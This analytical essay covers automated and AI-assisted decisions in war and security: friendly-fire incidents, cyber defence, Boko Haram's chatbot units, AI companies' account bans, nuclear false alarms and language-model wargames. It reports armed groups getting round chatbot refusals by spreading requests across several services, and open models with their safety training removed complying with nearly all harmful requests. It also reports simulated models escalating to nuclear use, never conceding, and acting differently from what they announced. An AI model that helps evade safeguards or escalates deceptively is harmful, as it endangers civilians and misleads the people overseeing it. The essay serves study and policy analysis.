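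Two senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crowe thought the altitude report alone was unlikely to have settled the decision, because the plane was still approaching, had not responded to warnings and was close enough to attack. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more plausible, since the reported descent, more than anything else, made the flight look like an attack, though Crowe was right that the captain had other reasons to fire.

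Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes but spent most of them on the gun battle, and Crist put his real decision time at less than a minute. A more automatic Aegis might not have saved the plane, because a rule to fire at any aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would also have destroyed it. Crowe recommended the more modest step of showing on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would modify the displays.

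### American jets over the Red Sea and Kuwait

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two US F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet. Air Force Times' *five minutes of chaos how the navy shot down its own jet* (2025) summarises the Navy's inquiry. The ship's IFF equipment and the data link it shared with the jets had been failing for weeks, but its crew assumed that both were working and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

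The jets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy later spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command gives more weight to human failures, listing too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues who would challenge a mistake. After someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," the officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

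On 2 March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, which many people took to mean missiles fired from the ground. But unnamed sources soon told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with early accounts, that blamed a single jet. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says the jet's pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

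*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service listed all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses in September. That settles which side was responsible but not how the losses happened.

If the reports are right, a person was in full control and had more information than a Patriot crew would have. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should query an unknown aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, go and look at the aircraft. An F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft at close range. The pilot who fired would also have had a chance to reconsider before the second and third shots. But nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Kuwaiti forces also had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti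 port the day before.

These cases can't show whether people or automatic systems make more mistakes without knowing how many friendly aircraft each could have shot at and how many real attacks each stopped. They do suggest that changing whether a person or a system decides to fire often leaves the original problem in place, because an automatic system and a frightened operator can both treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. The Tornado did not reply to the Patriot's signal, and the Gettysburg's crew could not rely on IFF or their data link.

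### Drones

Drones are often slow, so the case for automatic defence depends on how many arrive and how close they get before anyone detects them. A Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia uses against Ukraine, flies at about 185 km/h. If radar detects one 20 km away, the defenders have about six and a half minutes, more than the missile crew had in the earlier example. If 60 arrive together and there is only one operator, the operator has about six and a half seconds for each drone. If a soldier first sees a small drone when it is a kilometre away and flying at 100 km/h, it arrives in 36 seconds, and the soldier may need some of that time to pick up a weapon.

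Ukraine has tested a gun turret called Sky Sentinel that uses AI to find, track and shoot at drones with little human help. Its developers said in 2025 that a prototype had shot down four Shaheds. With some interceptor drones, an operator chooses the target and software steers the final approach. This division makes sense because a person has time to judge what the target is but may not have the reflexes to hit it. The operator may also be able to turn the interceptor away after launch, which isn't possible with a turret's bullets.

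Jamming a drone's radio link is easier to undo than shooting the drone down, because the defender can switch the jammer off, though a friendly drone that has already crashed is lost. Jamming fails against drones that navigate by themselves, which pushes defenders towards guns and missiles, where mistakes are permanent.

A wrong shot does little harm if it hits a stray drone over a closed military area, but it can do far more where friendly aircraft are hunting the same drones. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Al-Monitor's *US F-16 pilot in good condition after fighter downed near Iran* (2026) reports that the pilot was rescued in good condition and that the military said it was investigating the cause. International Business Times UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) lists friendly fire, Iranian fire and mechanical failure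 as possibilities. An unnamed US official told reporters that near misses are common in the strait because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles and "it's hard to tell what's what".

An automatic gun on an escorted ship would be prone to the same confusion. Its operators could restrict it to firing at objects too small and slow to be crewed aircraft, but then it wouldn't fire at cruise missiles, which would need a separate rule.

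### From an alert to a disconnected computer

Software already defends computer networks automatically, and this is usually less controversial because a mistake rarely kills anyone. Attacks can also move faster than people can respond. The security company CrowdStrike reported that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to another one, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. A night-shift analyst could respond in time to the average attack, but not to the fastest.

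The possible responses differ greatly in how easily someone can reverse them:

| Response | What it does | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Warns staff about suspicious activity | Yes, by dismissing the alert |
| Isolation | Cuts a computer or account off from the network | Usually, by reconnecting it, though lost work time is gone |
| Patching | Changes software to remove a flaw | Often, unless the change has stopped the machine from working |
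| Counterattack | Disrupts a computer that belongs to someone else | Often not, especially if it was the wrong computer |

Detection can run automatically almost everywhere. Its main drawback is the time staff spend checking alerts, and a team that receives thousands of false ones may overlook the real one.

It is harder to decide whether to automate isolation. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 office computers, and its software wrongly isolates 0.1% of them each day. If each of those ten computers takes half an hour to check and reconnect, the mistakes use five hours of staff time a day. Most organisations would accept this to stop an intruder from locking all their files. Suppose the same software, with the same error rate, also covers 20 computers that control a power station. It would wrongly isolate one about every 50 days, and a single error might shut down the plant. Automatic isolation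 makes sense for the office computers, but for the control room it is probably better to alert an engineer who is on duty all night.

An attacker can also exploit an automatic response. If software isolates any machine that appears infected, an attacker can make healthy machines look infected and so trick the defenders into shutting down their own network. Limiting how many machines the software may isolate per hour without human review would contain the damage from both this trick and an ordinary malfunction.

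### Automated repair

A patch can stop an attack before it starts, but a bad one can do more damage than the flaw it was meant to fix. In July 2024, customers' computers automatically installed a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of customers and waited an hour, most of the others would have been spared.

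DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two contests in automated repair. In the final of the first, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven computer systems found software flaws, repaired their own programs and attacked one another's without human help. A system called Mayhem won. The programs ran on a simplified operating system built for the contest, so the result showed that automated repair was possible but not that it was ready for use in a hospital. The scoring rules did account for the downtime that repairs can cause, because a team that replaced a program lost its use for a round.

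The second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025 and used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. On average they submitted a patch in 45 minutes. This is strong evidence that AI can write useful repairs quickly. The main risk of installing patches automatically is that they will disrupt an organisation's other software, and the contest could not show how often this would happen.

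Since then, AI systems have found flaws much faster than people have fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had been marked fixed. The true share could be higher, because some reports may have been recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger.

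If a maintainer needs two hours to check and test each fix, the remaining 4,866 would take more than 9,700 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. AI can write many of the patches, but somebody still has to decide whether each is safe to release. Installing patches automatically would remove that delay, but also the check. The choice should depend on how much time there is. A flaw that only the maintainer knows about can wait for tests. If criminals are already using it, a few hours of testing may do more harm than a bad patch, particularly when staff can restore the old version.

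### Striking back

Counterattack does worst on the three questions. It is rarely urgent, because the defender can usually block an attack without touching the computer it comes from. A mistaken counterattack may also hit a stranger, because attackers route their traffic through other people's machines. The computer that appears responsible may belong to a hospital whose staff do not know that anyone has broken into it.

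Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, told Wired in 2014 that the NSA was developing a system called MonsterMind, which could block cyberattacks and strike back without human involvement. Snowden objected that an attacker in one country could make an attack appear to come from another. Public evidence does not show whether the NSA ever let the system respond automatically.

In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malicious software from hundreds of American home and office routers, which Chinese state hackers were using to hide their activity. Agents obtained court warrants and tested the procedure on the same types of router beforehand. They also blocked reinfection, though owners could undo the block by restarting the router. The operation was slow enough for a judge to review it, and a mistake would have done fairly little harm.

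Organisations may generally isolate and patch their own computers automatically, but governments' rules on counterattack vary more. US law makes it a crime for a private company to break into an attacker's computer, even to recover stolen data. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that lets its police and armed forces enter and disable foreign servers used in serious attacks, but officials normally need an independent commission's approval first. The US military's rules are harder for outsiders to judge, because many are secret and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities.

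## What armed groups do with the same tools

Few armed groups have the radars or computer networks that an automatic defence needs. When they use AI, a member usually asks a commercial chatbot for advice and a commander decides whether to follow it. The most detailed evidence concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. It now has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's international network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), which does not.

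### Boko Haram's AI units

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two factions. She conducted the interviews in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). The interviews cover 2023 to mid-2025, but eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that only one former militant could speak about 2025.

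The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek at every stage of an operation. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that this included help with weapons and planning before an attack, tactical changes during it, and reviews of what had gone wrong afterwards. In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), a Lawfare podcast, Juelich says that commanders who captured unfamiliar equipment used to wait for contacts abroad to reply or send a trainer. A chatbot can spare them that wait, even if it gives less expert advice than the contacts would.

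Both factions set up units of five to 20 people for this work, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* says the leaders staffed them with trusted people from senior operational and technical roles. The units asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and managed the accounts and subscriptions. Mid-ranking commanders and their superiors could also use the tools, but ordinary fighters had to pass their questions up. Juelich explains that the leaders hold the group together partly by coercion and don't trust their foot soldiers. They also restrict the soldiers' access to phones and the internet.

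Foreign operatives, some linked to the Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected members. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a workshop held around a big screen. A former commander remembered it as the first time he saw OpenAI's logo.

This arrangement slows the group down, but it also means somebody with technical experience usually sees an answer before a fighter acts on it. Some former members knew that chatbots give false information and said they had to "supplement with our brain". Others seemed inclined toward automation bias. One told Juelich, "We believe it knows everything," according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Some interviewees described people dying in experiments that followed a chatbot's instructions.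 Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the people had misapplied them.

### How far the accounts can be checked

Juelich has studied Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she says that getting former fighters to talk still took a lot of trust. Few other researchers could have reached them. But those who agreed to talk are not a random sample of former fighters, so the interviews are much better evidence that the AI units existed than of how many commanders relied on them.

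Dexter Ingram, a former US counter-extremism official, points out in *The Handler Was the App* that the study rests on testimony, without server logs or forensic evidence. Former members might exaggerate to seem important, or play down their own actions. It is reassuring that the two factions' accounts agree, because the factions are rivals and different contacts trained them. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among several people who attended the same workshop.

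The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and the interviewees' examples show why that would be difficult. One former fighter said the group had sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. At the same 30% death rate, a force of 20 would lose six men, so deaths would fall without any improvement in tactics. To judge the advice, a researcher would also need to know how often the smaller attacks succeeded.

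Former ISWAP members said AI was crucial in learning to arm drones, but they had also used the internet and foreign assistance. ISS's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* reports that ISWAP carried out more than 200 attacks and killed at least 500 people in an offensive that began in early 2025. As with Maven in Somalia, comparing that offensive with earlier years would not isolate the effect of AI, because other kinds of help arrived at the same time.

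### Small gains and old tactics

AI will mostly make existing tactics cheaper, faster and easier, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 CSIS report by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian. They describe terrorist groups as conservative organisations, short of money and under pressure, for whom a failed experiment can be fatal. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group with a method that works has little reason to replace it. A chatbot can't supply money, trust between members or calm under fire. They expect AI to make less skilled attackers somewhat more competent, and to matter most in propaganda, recruitment, fraud and the other work that keeps an organisation going.

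In an essay for the Hudson Institute, the analysts Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke reject the assumption that any new technological capability must transform terrorism or radicalise large numbers of people. They see groups adopting technology slowly and selectively, and think people are more alarmed than the evidence justifies. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) notes that Broekaert's work with another analyst, Lucas Webber, found a significant increase in 2025 in plots involving commercial AI tools. But such a count would rise even if AI made no difference to anyone's plans, because chatbots have become so common that more suspects of every kind will have used one.

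The Boko Haram study seems to contradict the claim that adoption is slow, since members apparently began using chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the effects are modest. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, finds limited evidence that the technology significantly enhances groups' operational capability. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism researcher at American University, estimates gains of 5% or 10% in some activities, perhaps 20%, and only for some groups.

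Gains of that size can add up without being measurable. Suppose an attack works only if four things all go right, each with a 50% chance. About 6% of attacks would succeed. If AI raises each chance by a tenth, to 55%, about 9% would succeed, an increase of nearly half. A researcher would need data on roughly 1,300 attacks before the change and 1,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would therefore expect to find "limited evidence" whether the effect is negligible or fairly serious.

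The evidence on both sides also concerns chatbots from 2023 to 2025, which were far less capable than today's.

### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

An analysis in Asia Times of propaganda, guides and strategic writings from al-Qaeda and the Islamic State finds that jihadist networks use AI but differ in how they think about it. One reason may be that their branches have different needs. Bacon describes the media operation of al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, as efficient and already working in four languages, so it has had little need for AI. The Islamic State's Afghan branch wants new audiences and uses AI to reach them in more languages.

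CSIS cites reports that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda has also held workshops on AI propaganda, so the contrast is one of degree. The Islamic State may still be better able to spread what it learns, because it runs its provinces as a single network and sends trainers between them. Juelich infers that its other branches have probably had the same training as ISWAP, which is plausible, although her interviews covered only Nigeria.

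Public statements about AI are unreliable evidence of how armed groups use it. Some jihadist supporters argue online that AI is un-Islamic because developers trained it on Western voices and faces. Juelich thinks such disputes helped persuade analysts that groups were adopting AI slowly, while the groups had reasons to hide their use of it. Researchers abroad can also study propaganda much more easily than conversations in a camp, so propaganda may have seemed to make up a larger share of AI use than it did.

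### Why advice suits a group with few sensors

| | States | Armed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Satellites, phone records, cameras and files on millions of people | Scouts, informants and captured material |
| Computing | Data centres and classified networks | Laptops and paid subscriptions |
| Legal review | Military lawyers usually help to vet targets, though haste can weaken the check | Usually none, although the laws of war bind armed groups too |
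| Tolerance of error | A serious mistake may bring an inquiry, but the force survives | One failure can expose a whole network, but leaders may accept heavy losses among their fighters |
| Commercial models | Supplied under contract | Used through accounts that a company can close |

The data that a government or armed group has largely determines which kind of AI is useful to it. The NSA searched 55 million phones for a few couriers, and Israel's Lavender scored most of Gaza's population. An armed group has no comparable data. Suppose the army has raided a group's camps 20 times, 12 of them at night. The army's underlying rate of night raids could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so the group can't tell whether the army usually raids at night. A better model would not help, because 20 raids provide too little information.

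An armed group needs much less data of its own to get advice from a chatbot, because the developer has already trained the chatbot on a vast amount of writing that the group could never have collected. A user only has to describe a problem. The group can then combine the general answer with what its own people have seen, which is often recent and specific. ISS notes that the factions generally spy on a target before attacking it. A scout who walks past a building can see that it is a school, a fact missing from the database behind the US strike in Minab. That information can protect the people inside if the group wants to avoid hitting a school, but not if the school is its intended target.

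Better data can also give a government a large advantage over an armed group. Bacon, who recently visited Mogadishu, says the Somali government has installed cameras across the city that track vehicles, number plates and drivers, greatly reducing al-Shabaab's ability to use car bombs. She gives no figures, and other security measures may have contributed. Intense US air strikes have also made al-Shabaab restrict its members' phone and internet use for fear of detection. Commercial chatbots need an internet connection, so a group that stays offline to avoid detection can't use them for advice.

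Mistakes affect states and armed groups differently. If a state's software wrongly flags a man as a militant, he is the one harmed, and the agency may never find out. An armed group that follows bad technical advice from a chatbot may soon see its own members die, so it has a reason to test advice that its fighters depend on. That incentive gives no comparable protection to civilians, who have no lawyer and nowhere to complain.

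### Remote-controlled and AI-guided drones

The Institute for Economics & Peace's 2024 Global Peace Index counted 91 non-state groups that carried out at least one drone attack in 2023, up from six in 2018. A group that dropped a single grenade counts the same as one that attacks every week, so the figure measures how widely drones have spread but not how much damage they do.

It also reveals almost nothing about AI. A pilot who steers a drone by its camera feed finds the target, chooses it and flies the drone to it. A drone that follows a preset route is automatic, but it can do this with ordinary satellite navigation. An AI-guided drone uses software to recognise an object or find its way from its camera images, and may continue after losing contact with its pilot. Accounts of ISWAP's drones can easily blur these categories. The interviewees said that the people who armed the drones got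 advice from AI, which doesn't mean that AI was flying them.

CSIS warns that armed groups could add target recognition to drones using widely available software. If a drone keeps flying through radio jamming, that is some evidence of target recognition but not proof, because some pilots control drones through a long optical fibre that jammers can't affect. Examining the software on a recovered drone's computer would give investigators better evidence.

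### How companies cut off users

AI companies try to stop misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, running automated checks on how people use them, and employing investigators to look into suspicious accounts. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable an account, block related ones and work with law enforcement. Anthropic described automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships.

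Detecting members of armed groups is an extreme case of the base-rate problem, because they are such a small share of users. Suppose a company has 500 million users, of whom 1,000 belong to armed groups. Software that catches 80% of the members and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else would flag 800 members and about 50,000 other people, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Many of the people wrongly flagged might be journalists, students or novelists. A company can restore an account it closed by mistake, but reporting an innocent user to the police is harder to undo, so a person should investigate before the company makes a report.

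Members of an armed group also ask many harmless questions, such as how to repair a vehicle or organise supplies. An AI model would not normally refuse to answer these, and an investigator might recognise the user only from a pattern across many conversations. Boko Haram's units spread their conversations across several companies, so each company saw only part of the pattern. Former members described refusals and suspended accounts as manageable.

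Refusals also protect less when a group uses several chatbots. If six chatbots each refused 90% of dangerous requests, and their refusals were unrelated, there would be a 47% chance that at least one answered a given request. Real chatbots tend to refuse similar things, which would lower that figure, but a trained user who keeps trying would raise it. The companies say their safeguards have improved since the period Juelich studied. She wants them to test against organised groups that share what they learn. Tests that state the request openly, such as those on terrorist fundraising described by The Republic of Agora (2026), can find a weak safeguard but can't show that a strong one would stop a determined group.

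Juelich and Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, both support a centre where governments and AI companies would pool information about threats. The centre could connect accounts that look unremarkable on their own. It would need strict rules on what companies may pass on, because many flagged users would be innocent.

### Models that nobody can switch off

An open-weight model is a trained system that its developer publishes for anyone to download. When people run it on their own computers, the developer can't see their questions or cut off their access. Users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse some requests.

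Ingram describes a July 2026 test by Tech Against Terrorism, which gave 27 models about 2,500 prompts based on real cases. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a search engine offers. Two open models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The test used single questions in English and covered 26 of 151 types of misuse, so persistent users might get more help than it found. It did not measure whether a group could carry out what the answers described.

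Falcon3, which has open weights, was among the safest models in the test in the form its developer released, so openness alone did not make a model unsafe. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, though many models on such sites are variants of a few originals. An armed group blocked by one company's safeguards therefore has plenty of other models to try.

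Moving to these alternatives has drawbacks. The best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and running a large one requires suitable computers and people who can maintain them. Juelich's interviewees saw a shortage of technical expertise as their main limitation. Boko Haram relied on commercial services in the period she studied, so closing accounts could at least have interrupted its work. If companies become much better at closing accounts, groups with enough expertise will have more reason to run models themselves.

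### Overestimating a group

A government can also overestimate how much AI helps an armed group. Alex Thurston, a scholar of jihadist movements, argues in *Boko Haram Is Boring and Deadly* that the important questions about the insurgency concern manpower, motorbikes, light arms, captured munitions and the weakness of the Nigerian state. Boko Haram had been fighting for 13 years before ChatGPT existed. If officials attributed its recent success to AI, they might buy software to monitor chatbot use instead of strengthening the poorly defended bases it attacks.

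Repetition makes this mistake easier to make. Dozens of articles and briefings have described Boko Haram's AI units, but most of them trace back to Juelich's interviews with 27 people, so an official who has read ten of them has probably seen mostly the same evidence each time.

Fear of mass-casualty weapons can distort estimates further. Some former members told Juelich they were open to such weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle. Groups also need materials and organisation, and those that depend on local people for recruits and money risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and money, and did not rely on local support in this way. It killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its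 attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Bacon worries most about rare groups like this one, which had the intent and some scientific skill, and which AI might have helped overcome a technical obstacle.

Overestimating an ordinary insurgency also does harm. A government that thinks every militant has an expert adviser may accept more false positives when it scores suspects, or watch far more people than it needs. Bacon says that tools governments acquire for counterterrorism become tools of political repression, and that this is happening with the kind of monitoring she saw in Somalia. The resulting grievances could help al-Shabaab recruit.

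Juelich's findings may still be underestimates, because her evidence was already more than a year old when she published it and the models have improved greatly since. Security services could check her findings with evidence that most researchers can't get. If soldiers captured an AI unit's laptop with its chat history intact, analysts could see what the unit's members asked, how often the chatbot refused, and whether the group changed its plans afterwards.

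## Crises in which both sides decide at machine speed

Overestimating an armed group may lead a government to waste money and watch too many people, but a government that wrongly believes another nuclear power is about to attack may start the war it fears. The danger grows when both governments try to decide first, because each then has less time to find out that a warning is false.

### How two countries run out of time

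Suppose two hostile countries could each destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground. Their radars and satellites sometimes report attacks that aren't happening, but a ten-minute check always exposes the mistake. At first, each country plans to wait 14 minutes after an alarm before firing. But each also believes that whoever fires second will lose, so each tries to be two minutes quicker than the other.

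| Step | New waiting time | Effect on the ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both wait 14 minutes | Finishes with 4 minutes to spare |
| 1 | B cuts to 12 | Finishes with 2 minutes to spare |
| 2 | A cuts to 10 | Finishes just in time |
| 3 | B cuts to 8 | B fires 2 minutes before it finishes |
| 4 | A cuts to 6 | A fires 4 minutes before it finishes |

The first two cuts seem harmless because both countries can still identify every false alarm in time. After the fourth, neither country can finish checking an alarm, even though neither has become more hostile and their sensors are no worse. If each country has a serious false alarm every five years, and leaders who can't finish a check fire one time in 20, the risk of accidental war rises from zero to about 2% a year, or about one in three over 20 years.

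A false alarm can also cause the threat it reports. If a computer fault leads A to prepare its missiles, B's satellites will correctly detect the preparations. B will confirm them when it checks, and its response will then seem to confirm A's original alarm.

AI could shorten both the check and the wait. If it cut the check from ten minutes to three, B's eight-minute wait would again be long enough to finish it. If both sides then used the faster analysis to cut their waits to two minutes, the check would once more take longer than the wait. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could speed up escalation and also overwhelm leaders with information. This overload could make the check longer just as the wait gets shorter.

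### RYAN's missing examples

In 1981 Soviet leaders ordered their intelligence services to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". It also used a computer model, which a 1990 review for the US president's intelligence advisory board described.

The model combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data into a single figure for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45.

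A falling figure could mean that the Soviet economy was stagnating, which was weak evidence of whether Washington planned to attack. Nobody could test the danger level of 40, because RYAN's designers had no examples of a surprise nuclear attack. Conflict forecasters complain of a milder version of this problem, since they have few outbreaks of war to learn from.

The human reporting in RYAN had a different fault. Moscow told officers abroad to watch for signs such as lights burning late in the British defence ministry. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe in them. Moscow could then mistake these reports for evidence that its fears were justified.

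In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the US alert level in response. His advice stopped the kind of exchange in which each side's precautions confirm the other's fears. The 1990 review described the decision as fortunate but poorly informed, since Perroots did not know how worried Moscow might be. Historians still disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to expecting an attack, and it is unclear how much the Soviet computer model added to their existing fears.

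### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the US and Russia, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than half as long. Leaders have to decide how to respond in the time left after the launch is detected and assessed and they are briefed by phone.

| Date | What failed | How long people had | Why they doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
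| 9 November 1979, US | Data from a training exercise appeared on live warning screens as a large Soviet attack | The alert lasted about six minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980, US | A faulty 46-cent chip put false numbers of missiles into messages to command posts | Minutes | The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors showed nothing |
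| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | A new satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five missile launches | The duty officer had a few minutes to decide what to report | Five missiles seemed too few for a first strike, and no other sensor confirmed them |

Both American faults arose after the sensors had produced correct readings, so officers could compare the screens with those readings. Even so, in 1979 fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. Soviet observers could have seen some of these precautions without knowing the cause. If a rule in 1979 had required a decision within five minutes, the deadline would have passed before the alert ended.

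Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, had much weaker evidence. The computer rated its warning as highly reliable, but he distrusted the new system and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a malfunction and later admitted that he had not been sure. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but his superiors would have had very little time to act on his report. He considered how an enemy would behave, which the satellite system did not take into account. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack with only a few missiles.

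### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN reported the story based on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times summarised it in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

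An analyst used the chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which its recipients treated like any other. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely, discovered that AI had helped write the report and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

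One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but both governments would have had to make several more bad decisions before it led to nuclear war. Officials caught the error partly because a ship moves slowly. If the report had been about a missile about to launch, they might not have had time to check it.

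### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can't stage a real nuclear crisis as an experiment, so they simulate one with language models. The best-known early study, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partly repeated the experiment, describes the original design. In each simulation, eight fictional nations, all played by the same model, chose actions from a list over 14 simulated days. Rivera's team used three starting scenarios (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times.

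"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action that language models took in simulated wargames, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. It takes 30 offers of peace talks to offset one nuclear attack, so a few rare events can dominate an average. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

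Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each of three higher levels.

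| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went higher | Threatened a strategic strike or went higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Neither side chose any of the eight options for making concessions in any game. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

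Payne's paper gives the same figure, 95%, for nuclear threats and for tactical nuclear use. In 20 of the 21 simulated games, both sides made nuclear threats or went further, and in 20 games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* applies the figure to threats, while Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* applies it to tactical use, so both reports can be right.

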